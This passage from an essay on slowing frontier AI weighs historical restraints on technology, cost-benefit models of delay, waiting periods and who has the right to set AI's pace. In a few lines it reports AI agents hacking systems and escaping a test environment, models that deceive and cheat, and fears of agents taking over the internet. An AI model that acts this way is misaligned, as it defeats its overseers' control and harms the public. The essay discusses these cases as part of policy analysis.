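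Heritable gene editing, which changes DNA that children will pass on, met similar resistance. Many countries forbid it, and the US Congress has for years barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

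The He Jiankui case shows that a prohibition can survive a violation, since no wave of imitators followed. The authorities acted only after the twins were born, too late to prevent the violation. That delay is tolerable when one violation harms a few people. Grace finds it striking that countries reached similar rules without an explicit agreement, even though editing might have made them more competitive. But any such advantage would take a generation to appear, and parents who want healthy children can usually use embryo screening or donors instead. This restraint seems to have done little harm so far, although it could do more if editing became safe enough to prevent serious inherited diseases.

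### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but manufacturers resisted broader limits for years. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production. They soon strengthened it to require a full phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

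The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to limit CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay to comply. Every country eventually joined. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, began to support international limits in 1986. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell the replacements, so the treaty shifted its profits to other products more than it reduced them.

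Some producers violated the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The treaty survived because air samples revealed the cheating and because small amounts of extra CFC do little additional damage. The phase-out cost consumers less than industry had predicted, but some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to agree in 2016 to limit those too.

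### Nuclear power and the fuels that replaced it

Nuclear power is the best evidence that a society can hold back a technology worth billions, and that doing so can be a mistake. Utilities and many governments wanted it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares four countries' responses. France built reactors after the 1973 oil crisis and now gets about 70% of its electricity from them. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks ended nuclear power as a political option there. Italy closed its four plants by 1990, and 94% of voters rejected a revival in 2011. Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and shut the last one in 2023.

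Nuclear construction slowed in the United States, although the country never voted to stop it. Local protesters blocked individual plants from the early 1960s and built national organizations, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding safety rules, sometimes for plants already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. After 1978, companies did not start another reactor that they would complete until 2013, when work began on two in Georgia. Because they built fewer plants, companies also had less opportunity to learn how to build them cheaply.

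The number of lives lost by forgoing nuclear power depends on what people burned instead. A fifth of American electricity is about 800 terawatt-hours a year. AI Impacts uses estimates of about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. Replacing that much coal power with nuclear would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year, and replacing gas would prevent about 2,000. The figure for coal may be too high for the United States. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a National Research Council study which estimated that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year.

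Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that reactors worldwide prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009 and caused about 4,900. They assumed that coal would have supplied about 95% of the power if the reactors had not, and their estimate of prevented deaths could be four times too high or too low. The estimate covers reactors that ran, so it is only indirect evidence about reactors that were never built.

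Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, tried to estimate that second loss. They calculated that the slowdown in reactor building after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life. If each early death from pollution takes ten years of life, that is about 32 million deaths, 17 times as many as Kharecha and Hansen think all the world's reactors prevented. It is hard to see how unbuilt reactors could have prevented so many more deaths than all the existing ones. Makarin and colleagues warn against taking their figure literally, and they could not put a value on any meltdowns the slowdown may have prevented.

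The German estimates are the most careful because they compare what power plants did with what they would probably have done without the closures. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, puts the cost at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), put it at $12 billion and 1,100 deaths a year. Even at €3 billion a year, closing the reactors would be worth the cost only if it prevented the equivalent of one €300 billion accident every century. More than 81% of Germans nevertheless supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey cited in the paper.

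Germany could have closed its coal plants first and kept its reactors. The deaths from coal pollution are therefore evidence against closing reactors before coal plants, and only partly against caution about reactors. Similarly, the harm from slowing AI depends on what people use instead, which might be existing models, human workers or a less careful developer's product.

Two other findings by Makarin and colleagues should worry supporters of an AI slowdown. After Chernobyl, democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and those reactors had more accidents. A halt to new AI models could likewise leave people depending on older ones with worse safeguards. Fossil fuel companies also raised their campaign donations by about 40% in the election cycle when the disaster occurred, and newspapers that carried more of their advertisements published more articles against nuclear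 power. The industry's influence can't fully explain nuclear power's decline in the United States, where new construction had largely stopped years before Chernobyl. But a rival industry can profit from the public's fear, and AI's rivals could do the same.

Grace argues that regulators can slow down a technology they understand little about, because it is easier to make something work badly than to make it work well. The history of nuclear power supports this, but it also shows that regulators who do not understand which precautions matter can stop the safer technology and leave the more harmful one in use.

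### Where frontier AI fits

Four features help to explain why these restraints lasted or failed.

| | Value to those who build it | Who could build it | Ease of detecting a breach | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner | Doubtful without subsidy | A few governments and their planemakers | Very easy | Ordinary jets |
| Recombinant DNA | Small in 1975, large a decade later | Many laboratories | Hard | Few, but most work soon resumed |
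| Cloned or edited babies | Small | Many laboratories and clinics | Hard before a birth | Embryo screening, donors |
| CFCs | Moderate | A limited number of chemical companies | Fairly easy, from air samples | Available within years |
| Nuclear power | Large, but shared with the public | About 30 countries have done so | Very easy | Coal, gas, later wind and solar |
| Frontier AI | Very large | A few companies, mostly American | Easy for data centers, hard for what they compute | None for the most general uses |

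Restraint lasted longest when a technology's builders had little to gain from it or could sell a substitute. Frontier AI differs on both counts. AI Impacts estimates that the United States could save about $16 billion a year in direct costs by replacing coal with cheaper nuclear power, and much of that would go to customers. Anthropic alone had more revenue than that in the third quarter of 2026. Narrower AI systems could replace frontier models for some purposes, and Grace thinks they might do much of the medical work people hope for. But they can't replace a frontier model for a company that wants one system to do almost any office job.

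The small number of developers makes AI easier to restrain than gene editing. Heninger's AI Impacts essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain, so a government could regulate the hardware without watching every programmer. Heninger also argues that preventing a technology's invention is easier than stopping its spread, because innovation depends on a few places that are hard to rebuild elsewhere. For example, countries that build nuclear reactors today still use designs from before 1970. This argument applies less to AI, because Chinese developers are usually within a year of American ones.

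It is harder to judge how easily AI development could be detected. Nobody can hide the construction of a nuclear power plant for long, and a very large data center is also conspicuous. But inspectors may struggle to tell whether a data center is training a new model or updating a search engine, and a finished model can be copied as easily as any other file. It is also unclear whether rival states could check each other well enough.

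The table doesn't show how much cheating would make each rule fail. The harm from CFCs and nuclear waste grows roughly with the amount produced, so the ozone layer is better off even if only half the world's factories stop making CFCs. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, a rule that worked as well as the Montreal Protocol, under which some cheating went undetected for a few years, might still fail. Other harms people fear from AI, such as fraud or lost jobs, grow with use, so partial compliance would help a lot.

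Maas names other conditions that helped past restraint, including a long period of development with nothing to sell, control by a single institution, and public aversion. Writing before ChatGPT appeared, Maas judged these conditions weak or absent in AI. The first two are still weak or absent, but public aversion now seems fairly strong, judging by the 2025 poll on superintelligence. Disasters can turn such aversion into policy, even when they kill few people. Germany gave up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in Japan, to which the Japanese government attributes one death from radiation. By contrast, the hacking by OpenAI's agents did not persuade President Trump to support a slowdown.

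### Forgotten cases and failed attempts

Two habits make past restraint look rarer than it was. Maas points out that people remember the weapons that states built and mostly forget the ones they abandoned. People also tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

Other errors make the historical case for restraint look stronger. Maas attributes the early decline of the electric car to a culture that found gasoline engines more masculine, but gasoline cars could also travel farther. Some abandoned weapons were probably just expensive and not very useful. Even when people did fear the consequences, it is hard to know whether the fear or the price was decisive. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* carefully separates its three investigated cases from a longer list of merely plausible ones, which includes CFCs and human genetic engineering.

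A bigger problem is that these lists include only technologies people held back, not those they tried to hold back and couldn't. If 160 attempts succeeded, restraint usually works if another 40 failed, but hardly ever works if another 4,000 did. Nobody has counted the failures, so we can't use these lists to estimate how likely an attempt to restrain AI is to succeed.

The history of nuclear power can refute the claim that societies never give up a valuable technology. Italy went without its own nuclear power for decades, even though reactors were working in neighboring France, and in 2008 its government put the cost at more than €50 billion. This restraint also did not take a dictatorship, which some critics expect a long halt to AI would require. Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that no reactor begun from then on would start up in the United States until 2023. That person might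 have predicted a war or a police state, but safety rules and rising costs were enough to cause the delay.

Most of the global pauses Heninger found have lasted about 50 years. Few people who want to slow AI propose doing so for nearly that long, and a rule that had to hold for only two or three years would have less time to break down. But none of the five cases involved both profits as large as AI's and the lack of any good substitute, so even a two-year rule would require companies to give up more than most of these precedents did.

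## What a delay costs and what it buys

A rule that slowed AI for two years would delay benefits to the public as well as profits for the companies. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is even partly right, faster progress would save some people who would die during a slowdown. Supporters accept those deaths because they think a slowdown would lower the chance of a catastrophe that would kill far more people.

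Both sides can agree on the condition a delay has to meet. It is worthwhile if

Δp × L > B

where Δp is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, L is what the catastrophe would destroy, and B is the benefit people forgo by waiting. These are gains and losses for everyone, of which a company counts only its own share.

### The break-even point

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths but might also cause human extinction. A year's delay would then mean 30 million more deaths, or 0.375% of the population. The delay would save as many lives in expectation as it loses if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.6%.

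| Assumption | Cost of a year's delay | Loss from extinction | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 6 million lives | 8 billion lives | 0.08 points |
| AI prevents half of deaths | 30 million lives | 8 billion lives | 0.4 points |
| AI prevents all deaths | 60 million lives | 8 billion lives | 0.75 points |
| Half of deaths, counted in years of life | 300 million years | 320 billion years | 0.09 points |
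| Half of deaths, with future people counted | 30 million lives | About 1 trillion lives | 0.003 points |

The share of deaths that AI would prevent is a guess, and the break-even point is proportional to it. A slowdown that exempted narrower medical systems would cause fewer deaths. The slow spread of new treatments wouldn't reduce the number of deaths caused by a delay. If AI's benefits took ten years to build up, a year's delay would postpone every step, and the extra deaths would still total 30 million. The table's figures also depend on AI succeeding. If it has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the delay causes those 30 million deaths only in the other 80% of cases, and the break-even point falls to 0.3 points.

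Most people who die in a given year are old, so the row for years of life is based on ten more years for each person saved, while extinction takes 40 years from the average person alive. A delay is about four times easier to justify this way than when counting lives. If AI stopped people from aging, someone saved this year might gain centuries, but extinction would take those centuries from everyone else too, so the break-even point would move back toward the figure for lives.

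Counting future generations changes the answer most. In the last row, 100 million people are born each year for 10,000 years unless humanity dies out. Reducing the risk by about one chance in 30,000 is then enough to justify a year's delay. Waiting still carries some risk on this view, because something else may destroy humanity first. If pandemics and nuclear war together had a 0.1% chance a year of doing so, and AI would remove that danger, a year's delay would have to lower the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to be justified.

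Delays can also last longer than planned. If a one-year pause had a 10% chance of lasting 50 years, like most of the global pauses Heninger found, its expected length would be 5.9 years, and the break-even point would rise from 0.4 points to 2.2. The longer pause would presumably reduce the risk more, though probably not 50 times as much.

### Trading risk for consumption

AI may also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk that would be worth. In his model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by about 10% and carries a fixed chance of ending humanity. Society chooses how many years to use it, and if humanity survives, people keep the higher consumption forever.

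Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000. If the risk is 1% a year, one more year of AI costs 1% of six years' consumption, which is 6% of a year's consumption, and brings a gain of 10%. So it is worth starting. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12% and society should stop at once. In general, society should continue as long as

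δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly risk, v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, and g is the growth rate.

As people get richer, an extra dollar adds less to their lives, so v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, rises. With a 1% risk of extinction each year, society should stop when v has risen from six to ten. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and v rises slowly. It reaches ten only after 40 years of AI, when people consume 55 times as much as today and have run a 33% total risk of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, society should accept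 a total risk of only 2%.

With γ at 2, even unlimited consumption would make life only a sixth better than it is now, so no amount of wealth can justify a large risk of losing it. Many people probably feel this way about their own lives. Jones says he made up the yearly risks, and his aim was to show which assumptions matter. His results are still a good reason to distrust any argument that simply weighs trillions of dollars of growth against a small chance of extinction. They also imply that people who agree on the facts can disagree about the policy, because a poor person has more to gain from extra consumption than a rich one.

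Longer lives are an important exception. If AI prevents deaths, it gives people more years of life, which is also what extinction would take away, and extra years don't lose value nearly as fast as extra consumption does. Jones finds that large reductions in mortality can make even a large risk of extinction acceptable.

In the basic model, AI does not become safer while society waits. Houlden added that possibility in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024), and a correction to the code in August 2025 showed that a pause was best under some assumptions.

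*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) expresses the trade-off in money. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. An earlier draft compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

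Jones wrote about spending on safety, but the same calculation can cover income lost to a slowdown. A year's delay that cost each American $5,000 and had no effect on health would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of death by more than 0.05 percentage points.

### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines the case where AI greatly extends life. He thinks the choice to build superintelligence is like that of a patient with a fatal heart condition who has to decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because everyone now alive will die anyway unless medicine improves a great deal.

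He counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everybody dies at once. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy, compared with never launching, if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

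where x is the chance of disaster. The condition holds for any risk below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Life expectancy is a poor guide to what people want, however. As Bostrom acknowledges, few would bet their lives on a coin that doubled their remaining years if it landed heads and killed them if it landed tails. "Now or never" is also an unrealistic choice, because researchers may be able to make the launch safer by taking longer over it. So he works out the best time to wait:

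t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of an immediate launch, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
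|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work makes steady but moderate progress. If progress is very fast, the work is soon done, and if there is hardly any, people die during a wait that barely lowers the risk. Bostrom then adds refinements, including some aversion to risk and a 3% yearly discount on the future. The broad pattern holds, and launching at high risk can still be the best choice. For example, someone who starts with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait about eight years and then launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

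The formula overstates the harm of short delays. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant death rate, Bostrom has to assume that 2.5% of people, or 200 million, die each year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.8%, based on his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Most people alive today will die decades from now, and a short delay would not take away their chance at a longer life.

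With 0.8% in the formula, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the best wait is probably still years long. With a 5% starting risk and the same rate of progress, launching at once would still be best.

Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of his analysis. In 2003, he argued that very long delays can be worthwhile if future people count and the delays reduce the risk of extinction. He says his results don't support any particular policy by themselves.

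In the version of his model that is most useful for policy, Bostrom assumes that safety work speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can test it and use it to help them. He assumes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, before progress slows again. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before putting it into wide use.

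This advice depends on the burst of progress that Bostrom assumed and on developers being able to contain a finished system while they study it. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in 2026, so developers can't count on containment. Bostrom's reasoning also implies that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable.

### What researchers would do with the time

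A delay lowers the risk only if people use it to make AI safer. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 is that nobody could say how they would use the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently on their own and were barely capable of deception or cheating. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do deceive and cheat, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

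Amodei's argument could always justify waiting for the next generation of models, since researchers will presumably learn more from the models of 2027 than from those of 2026. He would probably answer that little time is left. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Bostrom points out that pausing too early is also risky, because people who see a pause achieve nothing may refuse the next one. But legislatures could have used extra time in 2023 to write laws and set up regulators, which doesn't require a misbehaving model.

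If the risk of extinction is 10%, roughly the lower end of Hubinger's estimate, a year's delay has to remove only about 4% of that risk to pass the break-even point of 0.4 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, the delay has to remove about 40% of it, which is a lot to expect from one year. The case for delay therefore depends at least as much on how dangerous AI is as on how quickly researchers can make it safer.

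Experts disagree about both. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz says Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years, according to Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). It doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. If that is right, a one-year delay could still pass the break-even test, but most of the danger would remain.

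### Unused computing power

A pause could make later progress more abrupt. If it stopped only training, chipmakers and researchers would keep working, and the means to build a much stronger model would accumulate. When the pause ended, developers could use this stored capacity, called an overhang, all at once.

At the growth rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, the first large model after a one-year pause could use 11 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would have reached that level through several intermediate models, and the public would have had a chance to discover the faults of each. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary home computers and nobody can control them any longer.

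This is a good objection to a pause that restricts only training, but it doesn't show that such a pause is worse than none. The jump at the end would take AI to roughly the level it would have reached by then anyway, and safety researchers would have had an extra year with the older models. The overhang would probably also be smaller than 11-fold, since investors buy chips expecting developers to use them. The pause would be better than none if that extra year is worth more than the experience people would have gained from the models it prevented.

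A well-designed rule can reduce this problem. A forum post by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that developers keep training but wait before using each new model for their own work, partly because better algorithms would pile up unused if training were delayed. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power companies can use for AI research, which would also slow the discovery of those algorithms. A regulator could also end a pause gradually by limiting how much larger each training run may be than the last.

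### Six weeks that buy two or three days

A narrow restriction may achieve little. Anthropic decided to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, but the AI Futures Project estimates that this delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the run will use better methods when it starts.

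Waiting periods delay progress more, because they apply to every new model. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept its 14-day wait as AI took over AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The project's median estimates are that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

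Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for superintelligence. They estimate that the 14-day wait would delay its arrival by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because developers can keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he hopes for. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be.

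Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and says Amodei now offers to slow to 85. That seems fair as a description of the calendar time gained.

A short delay also needs only a small benefit to justify it. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, postponing it by two and a half days would mean about 200,000 more deaths, and cutting extinction risk by 0.003 percentage points would make up for that. Anthropic's safety staff get six weeks to work before the run starts, with help from the people the company moved off capabilities research. If that work makes the next model noticeably safer, the delay is well worth a few days' lost progress. But six weeks is almost no help to a legislature that needs two years to pass a law.

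## Who may decide, and whether they would decide well

Even if a delay prevented more deaths than it caused, somebody would have to order it, and the order would bind people who never agreed to it. A few executives have no authority to decide for everyone else, but it is hard to say who does.

### Everyone affected

Many democratic theorists accept some version of the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have an equal say in it. This explains why a town may set its own parking charges but should not decide alone to dam a river it shares with its neighbors. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies the principle to AI, arguing that every person and community affected by AI systems has a claim to take part in shaping them. It concludes that such participation balances technical efficiency and democratic legitimacy better than leaving AI to markets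 or the state.

The principle counts against national legislatures almost as heavily as against companies. If frontier AI could kill everyone, a decision in Washington to speed it up endangers Kenyans as much as Texans. A decision to slow it down could also deprive Kenyans of a malaria treatment. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so on a strict reading Congress has no right to speed up or slow down AI, and neither does anyone else until there is a world electorate.

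A narrower version gives a say only to the people a rule binds. Congress could then regulate American developers, but foreigners would have no say over dangers that Americans impose on them. It seems more plausible that a country needs less consent from the rest of the world to slow its own companies than to race, because people usually need a stranger's consent to expose that stranger to a serious risk, but not to stop making something the stranger hoped to buy. This difference is smaller when slowing down would withhold a cure.

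Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has suggested how countries without frontier AI companies could protect themselves. In remarks published by the AI Now Institute, Tang says they should measure the harm foreign models do, much as they measure carbon dioxide, and keep a harmful model out of their schools and workplaces until it improves. This would give a small country some control over the AI it imports, but it would not give it control over an AI agent that breaks into its hospitals from abroad.

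Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply the mathematics of voting to AI development. They treat whether anyone should build a given system at all as the first collective decision. They count everyone affected as a stakeholder but accept that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight than others', and they want a democratic body, such as a council with expert advisers, to set the weights. But somebody has to choose the council, and people could disagree about who is entitled to choose it for the same reasons they disagreed about the weights. No procedure can authorize itself, so in practice the work has to start with existing governments, even though AI's effects cross their borders.

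### Himmelreich's five objections

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes most calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that the proposal rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a demand for legitimacy, and that it overlaps with existing institutions. He also argues that it uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices, and that it is morally short-sighted and creates moral problems of its own. He thinks it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it.

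More public participation can mean less equality, because some people have more time and other resources to take part. If a city holds ten evening meetings about an algorithm, a retired engineer can attend all of them, while a nurse with two jobs may attend none.

The claim about overlap is stronger for some decisions than for others. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool already answers to medical regulators and courts, so a new citizens' panel might add little. But by the autumn of 2026, no federal statute governed how fast companies could train frontier models, so participation would duplicate much less. Himmelreich himself proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. A law passed by Congress and carried out by an accountable agency would be much closer to that proposal than to what he opposes. His paper is therefore an argument about the form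 of collective moderation, and it gives little support to letting companies set the pace.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, answer the charge that the case for democratizing AI rests on weak grounds. If participation were valuable only because it produced better systems, it would be unnecessary whenever a panel of experts could produce even better ones. They argue that developers also owe people a hearing, because that is how developers can treat them as equals instead of dominating them. Part of their evidence is an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm did not make people think it was fairer, but letting them try other divisions and discuss the results did, even though 80% of the groups kept the algorithm's division. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that participants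 may simply have discovered that this division was the best available.

The experiment studied small groups whose members could talk to each other, which eight billion people cannot do. At that scale, people have to be heard through representatives, which brings the argument back to the institutions Himmelreich prefers. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight common arguments against democratizing AI as misconceptions, but grant that democratization may have real drawbacks. An essay from Publix, a journalism center in Berlin, adds that good collective decisions about AI need value judgements as well as technical expertise, which is true of decisions about its pace.

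### What Americans told pollsters

In the 2025 poll on superintelligence, about two in three US adults wanted nobody to build it, at least until it was proven safe. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 on how fast AI is moving.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether "the use of artificial intelligence is moving too quickly, too slowly" or about right | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
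| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should stop or slow work on powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the pace, or go faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% go faster |
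| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is "developing too fast, not developing fast enough" or about right | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

Support for slowing AI depended heavily on how pollsters worded the question. Quinnipiac and CBS polled adults about a week apart, and 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down in the Quinnipiac poll, compared with 55% in the CBS poll. The margins of error were 3.5 and 2.5 points, too small for chance to explain the 22-point gap. Quinnipiac's question gave a reason for the slowdown and a condition for ending it, which probably made it more attractive. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports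 a September poll in which an even smaller share, half of voters, said AI was moving too fast.

Democrats were warier than Republicans in all four polls with a party breakdown. But in three of them, most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast (54% in the Fox and AP-NORC polls and 59% in the Economist's). In the fourth, CBS asked what companies should do, and most Republicans were content with the present pace or a faster one.

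Polls cannot authorize a law, but they can refute claims about what the public wants, and these polls refute the claim that only a fringe of Americans wants slower AI. Deriving a policy from the answers is much harder. Frazier (2026) says in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling gives only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals. None of the five questions mentioned delayed medicines or China. Someone might say that AI is moving too fast because they are tired of customer service chatbots, and a limit on training runs would not help them. All five polls also left out the 96% of humanity who live outside the United States.

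### An elected government that chose speed

Collective choice does not necessarily mean slowing AI. In September 2026, President Trump, whom voters had elected, refused to support a slowdown and chose speed instead. Someone who thinks the public should control the pace of AI cannot accept its choice only when it chooses to slow down.

The refusal did not rule out other rules. According to Stanciuc, Trump told reporters "we can put guardrails", though days earlier he had dismissed the fear of extinction outright. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports that Barack Obama wanted the public involved in the decisions, and that Kamala Harris called for federal oversight and international agreements. The magazine also observes that governments can hold companies to account but may favor speed because they want to lead other countries.

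Winning an election gives a president the right to make unpopular decisions, so the polls do not make Trump's refusal illegitimate. But his decision had less democratic backing than a law would have. A bill to slow AI would need hearings, votes in both houses and a signature, and each legislator would have to take a public position, whereas Trump left the pace alone with a few remarks on a Sunday. If both are choices about something that endangers other people, it is odd that only one requires a vote. Congress could correct this by voting on whether to slow AI, even if it sided with Trump.

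Before the midterm elections, Democrats attacked the administration's resistance to regulating AI, according to a Washington Post report that Hendrix cites. In November they won both houses of Congress, so from January 2027 they will decide which bills reach a vote. Trump can still veto those bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

The midterm result is weak evidence that voters asked for a slowdown. Each vote covers AI along with prices, immigration and other issues, so the totals don't show how many people had AI in mind. Some who did may have wanted safer chatbots for children rather than slower training of frontier models. But a legislature does not need a special mandate for each law it passes. The midterms made it easier for Congress to decide on AI policy, though they did not settle which policy it should choose.

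### Four ways officials go wrong

A government with every right to decide may still decide badly, and economists and political scientists have described several ways in which regulation fails.

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to regulate, and it can happen without bribery. Suppose a rule would bring one company $10 billion and cost each of 300 million people $100. The public would lose three times as much as the company gained, but the company would hire lobbyists and hardly anyone else would contact the regulator. Officials also rely on the industry for information and often for their next job. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments depend on AI companies for their operations, and in some cases for investments and taxes.

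There is hardly a frontier AI regulator to capture yet, but capture might take the form of rules that only large firms can afford to follow. If a law required $50 million of safety tests for each model, Anthropic could pay for them with about seven hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a start-up with sales of $20 million could not pay at all. The tests might be worthwhile, but Anthropic would benefit from the law even if they were useless. A captured regulator can therefore make rules that are too strict as well as too lax, so strict rules do not prove that a regulator is independent.

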